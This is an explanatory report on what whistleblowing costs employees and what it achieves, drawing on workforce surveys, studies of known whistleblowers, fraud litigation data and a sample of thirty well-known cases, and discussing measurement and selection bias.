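# What whistleblowing in technology costs insiders, what it achieves, and what this means for AI developers

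## What whistleblowing is and how its costs and effects are measured

A whistleblower is a current or former member of an organisation who reports wrongdoing or danger there to someone who may be able to act on it. Examples include a nurse who reports neglect on a ward and an engineer who warns a regulator that a product is unsafe. The term came into use in the early 1970s, when the American consumer advocate Ralph Nader and colleagues applied it to people who put the public interest above their organisation's. Researchers have since studied what happens to whistleblowers and whether the wrongdoing they report stops. These outcomes need separate measures, because a report can stop wrongdoing and still end the whistleblower's career.

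Most researchers start from the definition in *Organizational Dissidence* (Near and Miceli, 1985), which describes whistleblowing as current or former members of an organisation disclosing "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" under their employer's control, "to persons or organizations that may be able to effect action". In their account, the whistleblower lacks the authority to stop the practice and has to persuade somebody who has it. Internal auditors and others whose job includes reporting misconduct still count as whistleblowers.

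The word "illegitimate" extends the definition beyond illegal acts. A practice is illegitimate when members of the organisation or the wider society do not accept that the organisation has authority to do it. Near and Miceli give the example of firms that required employees to buy their products until employees stopped accepting the rule. This matters in technology, where a product can be dangerous without breaking any law. The broader definition also means that the whistleblower need not be right. Managers may judge the same practice by different rules or know something that the employee does not, and researchers can seldom establish afterwards who had the better case.

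Scholars disagree about whether a complaint to one's own managers is whistleblowing. *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing* (Delmas, 2015) describes a narrow definition by Peter Jubb, which requires that the information go to an outside recipient and become public, because Jubb thinks publicity turns a tip into an indictment. But *Whistleblowing as a protracted process* (Vandekerckhove and Phillips, 2017) cites surveys of Australian public servants in which 97% of whistleblowing began inside the organisation and 90% never left it. A definition that excludes those cases also makes it impossible to compare what internal and external reports achieve. A broader definition is therefore more useful, with a distinction between internal reports, made to managers, a hotline, company lawyers or the board, and external reports, made to a regulator, legislator, court, journalist or the public.

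### Leaks, resignations and ordinary disagreement

A leak is a release of confidential information without permission. An employee who passes product plans to a rival is leaking but not whistleblowing, because the plans expose no wrongdoing. An engineer can blow the whistle without leaking by filing a lawful complaint with a safety regulator. Someone who gives a newspaper confidential documents about a hidden danger does both.

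In *A Justification of Whistleblowing*, Kumar and Santoro argue that to be justified, a disclosure must be relevant to its audience and of public interest. The whistleblower must also believe the information, have adequate evidence for it, and act with the right intent, which they judge by whether the person expects to risk more harm than he or she stands to gain. They respond to the political theorist Rahul Sagar's objection that people who leak state secrets have incomplete information and cannot foresee the consequences. Kumar and Santoro reply that every choice under uncertainty has this problem, and that good evidence of a crime or a gross violation of rights can outweigh it.

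These are tests of whether a disclosure is right, but they work poorly as a definition of whistleblowing because whistleblowers' motives are usually mixed. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) found signs of a moral motive in at least 87% of a sample of well-known whistleblowers and signs of a grudge in at least a third.

A public resignation means leaving a job and openly stating the reasons. It combines "exit" and "voice", the two responses open to a dissatisfied member of an organisation, a distinction Near and Miceli borrow from the economist Albert Hirschman. It is whistleblowing when the employee reports a particular wrong or danger as a reason for leaving. An employee who cites only a loss of confidence in the leadership may attract considerable attention but gives a regulator little to investigate.

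Ordinary internal dissent is disagreement with something the organisation is entitled to do. An engineer who argues for a costlier component in a design review is dissenting, while one who tells the safety department that a manager hid failed tests is making an internal report. In practice, people drift from one to the other. The sociologists Joyce Rothschild and Terance Miethe interviewed more than 200 American whistleblowers and found that many had become whistleblowers almost by accident, by mentioning a problem to a manager they expected to fix it.

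### From discovery to aftermath

Near and Miceli describe a disclosure as a sequence of four decisions. An observer decides whether an activity is wrong, and then whether to report it. Managers then decide whether to halt the activity, and then whether to punish the person who reported it. Many observers who decide that an activity is wrong never report it. Near and Miceli expect people to report when the wrong is serious, when they know where to take it, when they have money or family to fall back on and, above all, when they think a report will work. In a 1981 survey of US federal employees that they cite, about 80% said that whether a report would be effective was one of the two considerations that mattered most to them, while about 40% said the same of protection from retaliation.

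Retaliation is harm done to a person for reporting wrongdoing. It can be as slight as exclusion from meetings or as severe as dismissal, a lawsuit or threats. According to Near and Miceli, managers can also correct the problem and reward the employee, buy the employee's compliance, or attack the employee's credibility.

The cycle can then repeat with a new recipient. Vandekerckhove and Phillips traced this through the case notes of Public Concern at Work, a British charity that advises people on how to raise concerns about their workplace. Of 868 callers who had raised a concern, 484 had done so at least twice, 142 at least three times and 22 four times, which was as far as the researchers counted. About half went first to a line manager and another fifth to higher management. At the third attempt, about 60% still went to someone inside the organisation. Callers seemed to look for a more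 independent recipient each time, and they usually turned to a regulator or journalist late in the process.

Callers most often reported that nothing was done. Some reported an investigation, though many of them had little faith in it. Where managers retaliated, Vandekerckhove and Phillips sorted the treatment into informal pressure, such as close monitoring; loss of access to email or training; formal measures, such as demotion and suspension; and dismissal. According to an older theory, employers go through stages of denial, isolation and defamation before they expel the critic. The British notes show a gradual escalation of that kind, but a substantial share of callers were formally punished or dismissed straight after their first report.

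After a whistleblower is punished, a dispute over the punishment often displaces the original one. An employee who believes the punishment was illegal files a new complaint, and may need to prove that the original report was a protected disclosure, meaning one that met a law's conditions on who speaks, about what and to whom. Kenny, Fotaki and Bushnell interviewed 58 whistleblowers for *Post-disclosure Survival Strategies* and found that the expense of this fight can push people to settle with the employer, sometimes without an admission or apology. The settlement ends the personal dispute but may leave the original problem unresolved.

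### What a disclosure can cost

The costs to track are lost jobs, income and equity, legal bills, and harm to health, relationships and later careers. Kenny and colleagues tried to quantify most of these in a 2018 survey of 92 whistleblowers, nearly all of whom had reported their concern more than twice.

Of the sixty people who gave their earnings before and after, forty earned less, nine the same and eleven more. Among the forty who estimated their legal bills, five had spent under £1,000 and ten over £100,000. Of the 61 who estimated the hours they had put into their case, 24 gave a figure above 1,000. The Tech Worker Handbook's *The Outcome*, a guide for employees, warns that employers can also sue whistleblowers for defamation or breach of contract. Two thirds of the 92 said their mental health had worsened, while about a quarter said it had improved. Interviewees spoke of broken marriages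 and of children who had to change schools. Losses later in a career are the hardest to estimate, because blacklisting often happens by word of mouth and because past losses are a poor guide to the salary a person would have gone on to earn.

Kenny and colleagues put the average total cost at about £217,000 per person. They surveyed only people who had left their role because of a disclosure, and found them largely through support groups. Employees who reported a problem and kept working are missing, so the figure does not estimate the cost of an average report. The researchers suspect the figure is too low for people who lost their posts, because those in touch with support groups may have fared better than others.

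The survey did not itemise equity, which can make up much of a technology worker's pay. Equity consists of shares, or rights resembling shares, that "vest", meaning the employee earns them over time. An engineer who is granted 4,000 shares vesting evenly over four years and leaves after two keeps 2,000 and normally forfeits the rest. While the company is private, its shares are not listed on a stock exchange, and the engineer may have to wait until the company arranges or permits a sale, so someone with valuable shares can still be unable to pay a lawyer.

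Equity also gives an employer something to bargain with. In a non-disparagement agreement, a person promises not to criticise a company, often in exchange for severance pay or equity. A confidentiality agreement covers only secrets, but a former employee can break a non-disparagement agreement by criticising the company over facts that are already public. If a company makes equity depend on signing, employees who want to stay free to criticise it must give up money they may have thought they had already earned. Surveys of whistleblowers don't include people who sign and keep quiet.

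### What a disclosure can achieve

Effects on the cause fall into four levels:

1. **Attention:** journalists, legislators, colleagues or the public take up the matter.
2. **Official inquiry:** a regulator, legislature or prosecutor opens an investigation.
3. **Changed practice:** the organisation stops or alters what the whistleblower reported.
4. **Law or penalty:** legislators pass a new rule, or a court or regulator imposes a punishment.

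A cause need not go through these stages in order. A manager who fixes a fault after an internal report has changed practice without any publicity, and a company can pay a fine and carry on as before.

Success rates depend heavily on which effects count as success. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a support group for insiders at AI companies, had published six case studies of named technology whistleblowers by March 2026. It found "company impact" in all six but significant influence on new legislation in only two. It counted public scrutiny as impact, so a case could qualify on attention alone, and it did not ask the companies for their side. Whistleblowers' assessments of their own results also differ by type of effect. In the survey by Kenny and colleagues, 62% said they had raised awareness of the problem, and 26% said they had improved public safety.

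None of this shows that the disclosure caused the change. Near and Miceli later defined effective whistleblowing as the ending of a wrongful practice, within a reasonable time, "at least partly because of whistleblowing", and the causal part of that definition is the hardest to establish. Suppose an engineer reports a faulty sensor in March and the manufacturer replaces it in June. The manufacturer may have ordered the new part in January, or acted because a customer sued in April. Also, if people tend to report when they expect a report to work, as Near and Miceli propose, then more reports will come from places where change was already likely, and reporting will look more effective than it is. Better evidence would be an internal document that gives the report as the reason for the change, or a comparison with similar organisations where nobody spoke up.

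Selection bias arises when the outcome under study affects which cases come to light. Few people hear about a problem that a manager fixes after one conversation, or about a warning that everyone ignores. The available samples are biased in different directions. Vandekerckhove and Phillips studied callers to a British advice line and expect their sample to contain too many failures, because people whose report worked have little reason to call. Beri and Baker drew their 30 cases from lists of notable whistleblowers, so their sample contains only successful disclosures. Half of those whistleblowers made their first report outside the organisation, whereas at least four in five of the British callers reported internally first.

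## Surveys of whole workforces

Researchers can avoid part of this selection problem by surveying a broad sample of employees, whether or not they have ever reported anything. The largest such surveys cover public servants in the United States and Australia and company employees around the world. Between about a fifth and just under half of the people who reported wrongdoing say they suffered for it, depending on the survey. Much of that variation comes from differences in what the researchers asked and whom they counted.

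### How many employees report, and how many suffer for it

The longest series of surveys comes from the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board, an agency that hears federal employees' appeals and studies the civil service. For *Blowing The Whistle* (2011), the Board asked federal staff whether, in the past year, they had personally observed or had direct evidence of illegal or wasteful activity in their agency. About 42,000 people, or 58% of those invited, answered in 2010, and 11% said yes. About a third of them had not reported what they saw. Of those who had, 43% said that others had identified them as the source, and 36% of those identified said that managers had retaliated against them or threatened to.

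The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's *Whistleblowing in the Federal Government* (1993) found that the rate rose from 24% in 1983 to 37% in 1992, even though Congress had strengthened the legal protection of federal whistleblowers in 1989. Over the same period, the share of observers who reported rose from 30% to 50%.

The Board assumes that people can suffer for reporting wrongdoing only if others know they made the report. In 2010, 43% of those who reported wrongdoing were identified, and 36% of that group faced reprisals or threats. On the Board's assumption, that amounts to about 15% of everyone who reported, down from about 20% in 1992. The share fell because more people stayed anonymous, while the risk for those who were identified hardly changed.

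About 400 people in the 2010 survey described the reprisals they faced. Nearly two thirds said that colleagues or managers had shunned them, half had received a poor performance appraisal and 39% had missed a promotion. Another 15% had been demoted, up from 3% in 1992. With so few respondents, each of the 2010 percentages could be off by about five points. The law does not cover shunning, the most common complaint, because it bans only retaliatory "personnel actions", such as a demotion or a transfer.

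Australian researchers found a lower rate in the first round of a project called "Whistling While They Work", led by A. J. Brown of Griffith University. *Whistleblowing in the Australian Public Sector* (Brown, 2008) reports the answers of 7,663 staff in 118 government agencies, who worked through a list of 38 kinds of wrongdoing. About 12% of them had reported a matter of public interest, such as corruption or waste, when it was not part of their job to do so. Of these whistleblowers, 22% said that managers or colleagues had treated them badly for it. Managers were responsible twice as often as colleagues. The other 78% said they had been treated well or the same as before, but the researchers estimate that 43% of all the whistleblowers suffered extreme stress.

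The second round covered companies and charities as well as government bodies. *Clean as a whistle* (Brown, 2019) draws on responses from 17,778 people in 46 organisations in Australia and New Zealand. Of those who had reported wrongdoing, 42% said that managers or colleagues treated them badly. The researchers also asked managers and staff in roles such as audit and human resources about cases they had handled or knew about, and they said the reporter was treated badly in 34% of them. People on the employer's side have some reason to play down bad treatment, so given their answers it is hard to dismiss the reporters' complaints as mere grievance.

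The Ethics & Compliance Initiative (ECI), an American organisation that studies business ethics, surveys company employees in many countries. In its 2023 Global Business Ethics Survey, 46% of people who had reported misconduct said they had faced retaliation, the same share as in 2020. These figures come from a summary by Jaclyn Jaeger on the legal news site JD Supra.

Surveys of this kind also pick up reports that ended well. In Brown's 2008 study, 63% of whistleblowers said their report was investigated, and 56% of those, or about 35% of all the whistleblowers, said the organisation improved as a result. In the 2019 study, 41% of ordinary employees who reported wrongdoing said their report led to positive change, while managers and governance staff said the same of 63% of the cases they described. Employees were less likely to know how an investigation had ended, which may explain part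 of the gap. Both figures are far higher than the experience of callers to the British advice line would suggest.

### What raises the risk

In the meta-analysis *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005) pooled 193 correlations from earlier studies, covering 26 samples and 18,781 people. They found that features of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing predicted people's intention to report better than they predicted actual reporting.

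In 1992, 69% of US federal employees said they would be likely to blow the whistle on their own supervisor, and 92% on a contractor, yet only half of those who had seen wrongdoing reported it. Polls that ask people what they would do are therefore weak evidence of what they will do. Oelrich (2021) complains in *Intention without action* that scholars had done little to examine this gap since the meta-analysis. Among the federal employees who did not report wrongdoing they had seen, the most common reason was that they thought nothing would be done (59%), while 33% feared retaliation.

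Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran found that workplace context was the best predictor of retaliation. Brown's 2008 Australian study is consistent with this. It found no sign that mistreated whistleblowers were more disgruntled or more prone to conflict than other whistleblowers, but the share who complained of bad treatment by management ranged from almost none in some agencies to as much as 46% in others.

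The factor most strongly linked to bad treatment by management was an investigation that went outside the organisation. External reports may well provoke managers, but Brown points out that people could instead have gone outside because their managers had already mistreated them. That would fit the British case notes, in which outside reports usually came late.

Reporting serious wrongdoing also raised the risk of retaliation from both managers and colleagues, yet people are especially willing to report some of the gravest matters. In the 1992 federal survey, 78% of those who saw bribery or a danger to public health or safety reported it, compared with 35% of those who saw somebody use an official position for personal benefit.

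Managers were also more likely to mistreat a whistleblower who accused somebody senior to them, or who had been a target of the wrongdoing. Colleagues were more likely to mistreat one when several people had taken part in the wrongdoing, or when the whistleblower worked in a group of fewer than 20. A problem that runs through a whole department will often meet several of these conditions.

Bad treatment was more common when an investigation produced no positive result, and the whistleblowers who suffered it had expected more support from management than the others had. In the 2019 study, treatment was worst when a report combined a public interest concern with a personal grievance, such as when an employee reports fraud and also complains of bullying by the person responsible. Managers and governance staff said the reporter was treated badly in 54% of these cases. Brown's explanation is that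 managers can mistake such a report for a purely personal complaint, choose the wrong kind of investigation and accidentally reveal the reporter's name. But managers also said that people with grievances were more likely to have been in dispute with their employer beforehand, so some of the hostility may have begun before the report.

An early analysis from the same project suggested that whistleblowers were no less likely to get support in organisations with weaker official policies than in those with stronger ones.

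### Why the rates differ so much

The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's 2010 survey of federal staff produced three quite different rates. When the Board asked identified reporters about "some type of reprisal or threat of reprisal", 36% said yes. When it gave them a list of possible effects, 22% chose "actual reprisal". The Board's *Perceptions of Prohibited Personnel Practices* (2023) reports the third figure, the 8% of all staff with a view on the matter who said that an official in their work unit had punished or threatened somebody for whistleblowing. Most of these people had never reported anything themselves.

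That last measure rose to 14% in 2016 and fell to 6.5% in 2021. Comparing the 6.5% with the older 36% would wrongly suggest that retaliation had almost vanished. Even the fall since 2016 is uncertain, because only a third of those invited answered in 2021 and, as the Board notes, remote work during the pandemic may have given staff fewer chances to see how officials treated others. The Board has since revised the 2021 data but said in *Already Existing Reports that used the Original Merit Principles Survey 2021 Data* (2025) that it would not update the report.

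Wording made an even bigger difference in Australia and New Zealand. In the second round, 42% of people who reported wrongdoing said they were treated badly, but 81.6% had experienced some negative repercussion, according to Third Sector's *An overwhelming 81 per cent of whistleblowers face negative repercussions*. Stress can count as a repercussion even when nobody caused it deliberately.

Much of the apparent doubling between the two Australian rounds, from 22% to 42%, is probably due to a change in who was counted. The first figure excludes personal grievances and reports that people made as part of their job. The second includes both, and about a third of its reports concerned only workplace grievances. IBAC, Victoria's anti-corruption commission, says the proportion of public-sector whistleblowers who are mistreated appears to have changed little between the two rounds.

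| Survey | Whose answers count | What they said happened | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal staff, 2010 | Reporters whom others had identified | Reprisal or threat by management | 36% |
| US federal staff, 2010 | Reporters whom others had identified | Actual reprisal | 22% |
| US federal staff, 2010 | All staff with a view | Retaliation, or a threat of it, against anyone in the work unit | 8% |
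| Australian public servants, 2008 study | Public-interest reporters acting outside their job duties | Bad treatment by managers or colleagues | 22% |
| Australia and New Zealand, 2019 study | Everyone who reported wrongdoing | Bad treatment by managers or colleagues | 42% |
| Australia and New Zealand, 2019 study | Everyone who reported wrongdoing | Any negative repercussion | 82% |
| Global Business Ethics Survey, 2023 | Employees who reported misconduct | Retaliation | 46% |

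A much-quoted rise in reported retaliation in the US may also be partly due to changes in the survey. In the *Global Workplace Survey* (2018) by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative (ECI), 44% of US employees who had reported misconduct said they suffered retaliation, double the 22% of 2013. But ECI updated its measures in 2017 and combined its American and global surveys, according to its *State of Ethics & Compliance in the Workplace* (2021).

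All of these averages mix minor and serious reports. In the 2010 federal survey, the most serious wrongdoing people had seen was usually waste, with 39% naming a badly managed programme and fewer than 5% naming a danger to public health or safety. The overall rate of reprisal therefore mostly reflects complaints about waste and rule-breaking. It probably understates the risk of reporting a grave danger, because seriousness was linked to mistreatment in the Australian data.

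Nearly all the figures also depend on the employee's own judgement of why something happened. The Board acknowledges that some respondents may have suffered real retaliation, while others may have mistaken a poorly explained decision, made for different reasons, for retaliation. Employees may also fail to recognise real retaliation. Someone quietly dropped from a promotion list, for example, may never connect it with a report they made the year before.

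### Who is missing

The most serious gap in these surveys is that they miss people who have left and not returned. Of the federal employees who described a reprisal in 2010, 9% said they had been fired. This puzzled the Board, because a fired employee could be in the sample only after getting the job back or finding another federal job.

Brown's 2008 study also sampled only current staff. The researchers judged that, even on very pessimistic assumptions about former employees, the share of whistleblowers who were mistreated would be unlikely to exceed 30%. Raising the rate from 22% to 30% would require about 11 mistreated whistleblowers who had left for every 100 whistleblowers still employed. That allowance may be generous for the Australian public service, where jobs are fairly secure, but it would be risky to assume the same for a private company that can dismiss people easily.

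A 2026 survey for New Zealand's Chief Ombudsman suggests how much the missing group could matter. About a third of the people who had reported serious wrongdoing in the previous year said they lost their job as a result, according to Waatea News' *Whistleblowers Paying the Price as Ombudsman Survey Exposes Workplace Retaliation*. That figure is uncertain because it must rest on few respondents. The New Zealand Ombudsman found that 24% had witnessed serious wrongdoing and that 37% of those had made a protected disclosure, or about 9% of the sample. Studies of known whistleblowers, many of whom have lost their jobs, tend to find even higher rates.

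The surveys also cover short periods. The federal survey was limited to reprisals in the past 12 months and the first Australian survey to wrongdoing in the past two years, so they would miss a lawsuit or blacklisting that came later.

Workforce surveys also contain very few people who went public. In the first Australian study, fewer than 1% of whistleblowers ever went to the media. In the 2010 federal survey, 0.6% of those who had seen wrongdoing did so, or roughly 30 of the 42,000 respondents. That is too few to show what usually happens to an employee who talks to a journalist.

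## Studies of known whistleblowers

To study what happens to whistleblowers who lose their jobs or go public, researchers usually find them through support groups, court files or news reports. They can then follow these people's health and careers over many years, but selection bias prevents them from estimating how common harm is among whistleblowers.

### Health

There is little research on whistleblowers' health. *The Health Consequences of Speaking Out*, a 2012 review, found few studies of their mental health and quoted a psychiatrist who had complained in 1993 that there was "no guidance on how best to care for them".

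The sociologists Rothschild and Miethe published some of the bleakest figures in 1999. Of the American whistleblowers they studied, 84% had suffered severe depression or anxiety, 69% a decline in physical health, 66% a severe financial decline and 53% problems in their family relations. The study had no comparison group, so the figures don't show how much worse off whistleblowers are than other people.

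Van der Velden, Pecoraro and colleagues (2018), in *Mental Health Problems Among Whistleblowers*, surveyed 27 Dutch people who had eventually reported wrongdoing outside their organisation. Sixteen were in contact with an expert group for whistleblowers and eleven with a government advice centre. The researchers matched each whistleblower with five people from a national survey panel who had the same sex, age group, education and type of household. On a general mental health scale, 44% of the whistleblowers had very severe problems, compared with 7% of the matched group and 24% of a group of cancer patients. After the researchers adjusted for differences such as age and education, the gap between the whistleblowers and the cancer patients was no longer statistically significant.

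They also concluded that whistleblowers had worse mental health than people with work disabilities, but the evidence for this is weaker. The unadjusted figures were 44% for whistleblowers and 34% for the disabled group. The difference became significant only after adjusting for several factors, including whether people had a paid job, and nobody in the disabled group had one.

A more detailed questionnaire measured particular symptoms. A symptom counted as severe if its score was in the range reached by only 20% of the Dutch population. By that standard, 54% of the whistleblowers had severe depression, 52% severe sleeping problems and 46% severe anxiety. The paper also reports that 85% had at least one severe problem, but this figure is harder to interpret. There were five scales, so an ordinary person also has five chances to score in the top fifth. If the scales were unrelated, 67% of the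 population would do so at least once. The population's real figure is probably lower, because anxious people are often depressed as well, but it must be more than 20%.

About half of the 27 had blown the whistle at least four years before the survey, and their health was not significantly better than that of the others. The harm may last, but with about 13 people in each half, the survey could have detected only a very large difference, and people who recovered may have lost touch with the support bodies. The researchers also had no record of anyone's health before the disclosure, although they think it very unlikely that more than 80% of the group already had such problems.

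Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello (2010), in *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, interviewed 26 people whose lawsuits had helped the US government recover money from drug makers. Thirteen reported health problems caused by stress, such as panic attacks, insomnia, shingles and migraine. The suits took about five years on average. Four of the 26 had never worked for the company they accused, and none of these four described a serious personal toll. This suggests that the strain comes more from fighting one's own employer than from a long lawsuit, though four people are too few to prove much.

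Employers can also use mental health against a whistleblower. Van der Velden's team cites earlier studies in which employers sent between 10% and 42% of whistleblowers to a psychiatrist as a reprisal. *Mental Health as a Weapon* (Kenny, Fotaki and Scriver, 2018) focuses on the role of mental health in retaliation. Psychiatric referrals are therefore a poor measure of harm, since a referral may mean that the whistleblower is ill or that the employer wanted them to look ill.

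### How 20% and 90% can both be correct

How a study finds whistleblowers can greatly change the rate of retaliation it finds. Suppose 1,000 employees report wrongdoing and 200 of them (20%) suffer retaliation. A support group for whistleblowers hears from 50 of the 1,000, and 45 of those 50 (90%) suffered retaliation.

| | Suffered retaliation | Did not | Total | Share who suffered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
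| In touch with the support group | 45 | 5 | 50 | 90% |
| Not in touch with it | 155 | 795 | 950 | 16% |
| Everyone who reported | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 20% |

A researcher who surveys all 1,000 gets 20%, and one who surveys the support group gets 90%. Both figures are correct. An employee deciding whether to report needs the 20%, because it is the risk for people who report. The 90% is useful to someone who runs a support group and wants to know what its members have been through.

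The figures differ because 45 of the 200 people who suffered retaliation contacted the group (22.5%), but only 5 of the 800 who suffered none did (about 0.6%). People who suffered retaliation were 36 times as likely to be in the sample. A larger sample would not help if the researcher found people in the same way. To correct the 90%, the researcher would have to know how likely each kind of person was to contact the group, which researchers rarely know.

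The harm also looks more severe in the group than it is among everyone who reported. Suppose employers dismissed 40 of the 200, and 30 of those 40 joined the group. Employers then dismissed 4% of everyone who reported but 60% of the group.

*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) cites reviews of randomly selected whistleblower complaints, conducted by two American advocacy organisations, the National Whistleblowers Center and the Government Accountability Project. More than half of the people who complained said their employer had fired them, and over 90% had faced reprisals or threats. These figures may overstate how often whistleblowers face retaliation, because the reviews left out those who had nothing to complain about.

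Advisers face the same difficulty. *The mental health effects of whistleblowing*, which draws on work with whistleblowers in several industries, says that retaliation in most cases destroys their lives and mental health. That may well be true of those who seek help, but it may not be true of whistleblowers in general. In 1996, Near and Miceli asked in *Whistle-Blowing* whether most whistleblowers really suffer retaliation, and blamed the persistence of myths on scholars in different fields who did not combine their findings.

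### Jobs and income

Researchers can avoid relying on support groups to find whistleblowers by starting from the wrongdoing. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) collected 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They identified the cases through shareholder lawsuits, leaving out those that judges had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million, and read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed the fraud.

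In 27 cases the whistleblower was an employee. Ten of these employees concealed their identity. Of the 17 whose names became known, 14 (82%) said they had been fired, quit under pressure or seen their duties change significantly.

The 82% is a rough figure because it covers only 17 people and relies mostly on their own accounts. In 29% of the named cases, the employee also sued for wrongful dismissal, and the researchers could not tell whether the company had fired the employee for reporting the fraud internally or the employee had exposed the fraud in revenge for being fired. The researchers also describe a bias that could make the figure too low. Employees who expected to suffer most probably kept quiet, so those who spoke up may have suffered less than a typical colleague would have.

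The US Justice Department pointed Kesselheim and colleagues to 17 cases against drug makers that had ended in settlements. All were brought under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue a company for defrauding the government and keep a share of the money recovered, usually between 15% and 30%. The researchers identified 42 whistleblowers in these cases and interviewed 26 of them (62%).

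Of the 22 interviewees who had worked for the accused company, 18 said it had pressured them. Five lost their jobs and five described being blacklisted. Four said the company had tried to win them over, for instance with money or a promotion. At least eight suffered severe financial losses, and one of them lost two houses and all his retirement savings. After the settlements, only two of the 22 still worked in the drug industry.

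All 26 eventually received a reward, with a median of $3 million after legal fees and tax. Most still thought this was small compared with the time they had spent and the damage to their careers, although 22 felt they had done something important. Since everyone in the sample had won, Kesselheim and colleagues expect that whistleblowers whose cases failed fared worse.

Drug and Device Law (2010), a blog by lawyers on the industry's side, dismissed the study as a summary of conversations and as policy advocacy presented as science. The objection is partly valid, because the accounts of retaliation come from one side and, as the researchers acknowledge, depend on memory. It applies less to the finding that 20 of the 22 insiders left the industry, which requires little interpretation.

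Other interviewers have described losses that last for years. Like Kenny and colleagues, the political scientist C. Fred Alford drew partly on a support group. He called his 2001 book *Whistleblowers: Broken Lives and Organizational Power*.

Dey and colleagues reached a milder conclusion from a much larger set of cases. They began with more than 5,000 False Claims Act lawsuits filed between 1994 and 2012, and identified about 1,600 employee whistleblowers from the court documents they could obtain. Among those who had first complained internally, 37% said the company had fired them, 16% that it had harassed them and 10% that it had threatened them. About 20% described no retaliation.

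The researchers found career histories for 89 of these whistleblowers on a professional networking site. These whistleblowers were out of work for about a year on average. The next job was at least as good as the old one for 52% and worse for 10%, while another 21% became self-employed. They had started their most recent job an average of eight years after the lawsuit. In that job, 58% were doing at least as well as before, and by then 42% had changed industry.

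This can be reconciled with the drug industry interviews, because somebody shut out of one industry can still find a comparable job in another. Being shut out is a smaller loss for an accountant, whose skills are useful almost anywhere, than for a specialist whose skills only a few companies need.

The researchers also compared 86 whistleblowers with 86 colleagues of similar age in similar jobs at the same companies. The whistleblowers' incomes were 7% to 9% lower, a loss of up to $6,500 a year, and the gap was still there after ten years. In the first year, they were more likely to face court judgments or legal claims on their property. They were no more likely to go bankrupt or get divorced.

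The income result has a serious weakness because the researchers could not see anyone's salary and instead used the median income of each person's neighbourhood. A whistleblower who lost half their salary but stayed in the same house would show no loss. The job histories may also make whistleblowers' careers look better than they were, because people with successful careers have more reason to keep a public profile. On the other hand, the sample is missing some of the people who suffered least, because about 2,500 lawsuits from the period remained under court seal, a few of them because the whistleblower still worked for the company.

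Dey and colleagues argue that rewards make up for the lost income. They estimate the expected reward at about $140,000 by multiplying an 18.5% chance of a settlement by an average settlement of $3.8 million and a whistleblower's share of 20%. That is more than 20 times the annual loss of $6,500. But fewer than 30% of the lawsuits ended in a settlement, so most people who filed probably received nothing. The calculation also leaves out legal fees and tax, and successful whistleblowers waited about four years for the money.

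The court records suggest that employers often retaliate against employees who sue, and that most of those employees rebuild their careers but a minority are ruined. An average can't show how large that minority is.

### Rewards and who comes forward

Dyck and colleagues studied who exposes corporate fraud, excluding 64 cases that the company's own management or board had revealed. Employees exposed 17% of the remaining 152 cases, more than any other group. Short sellers, investors who bet that a share price will fall, exposed about 15%, and journalists and industry regulators exposed 13% each. Auditors exposed 10.5%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main American financial regulator, exposed 7%.

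In these figures, the researchers credited whoever first brought a scandal to light, who may not be the person the public remembers. For the energy company Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee the press called the Enron whistleblower.

Employees came forward far more often where they could expect a reward. In healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills and fraud often falls under the False Claims Act, they exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. The three whistleblowers in the sample whose reward suits had settled received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million.

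Since there were only 27 employee cases, the 41% probably represents about nine people. The researchers tested other explanations and found no sign that employees were more likely to come forward in regulated industries generally. The result also held when they accounted for the number of management layers at companies in each industry. Healthcare did not have the higher share of frivolous lawsuits that one might expect if rewards encouraged false accusations.

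Dey and colleagues ran a stronger test by comparing courts rather than industries. Three appeals court rulings between 1994 and 2007 made False Claims Act suits more lucrative in some parts of the United States. Whistleblowers filed about 7% more suits in the affected courts than in the others, and a slightly larger share of suits ended in a settlement. The share of employees who had first raised the problem inside the company did not fall.

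All 26 whistleblowers interviewed by Kesselheim and colleagues said that the reward had not motivated them, and most spoke of integrity, justice or public safety. The researchers point out that people may be reluctant to admit to a financial motive. But only six had set out to use the reward law. Others learned of it when they consulted a lawyer about another matter, such as unfair treatment at work, or when family or friends urged them to sue. A reward may therefore bring in people who were not looking for one, for instance by making a lawyer more willing to take the case.

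Protection without a reward had no visible effect in the fraud data. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave employees of listed companies more protection against dismissal for reporting fraud, yet the share of frauds that employees exposed fell from 18% to 13%. But auditors' share rose from 6% to 24% over the same period, so employees could have exposed just as many frauds as before even though their share fell. The data also end in 2004, so the law had little time to work.

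### Thirty well-known cases

Beri and Baker looked beyond fraud. They drew 30 names at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project. They spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, reading interviews, news reports and academic work. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy. Nearly three quarters took place in the United States.

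The typical whistleblower in Beri and Baker's sample was a well-educated man in his mid-forties who worked for an organisation with more than 10,000 employees. At least 90% were insiders, and about four fifths of the insiders were executives or mid-level staff. At least two thirds first reported the problem within a year of discovering it.

| What happened to the whistleblower | At least | At most |
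|---|---|---|
| Retaliation of any kind | 57% | 67% |
| Harassment | 27% | 37% |
| Unjust dismissal | 20% | 30% |
| Death threats | 13% | 23% |
| Career harmed | 43% | 57% |
| Little or no effect on career | 23% | 40% |
| Career helped | 17% | 30% |

The ranges reflect gaps in the public record. Beri and Baker found clear evidence of retaliation in 17 of the 30 cases and could not tell in three more, so the rate in the sample is between 57%, if none of those three suffered retaliation, and 67%, if all three did. The ranges do not account for sampling error. With only 30 cases, the true rate among everyone on the lists could easily be 15 points higher or lower.

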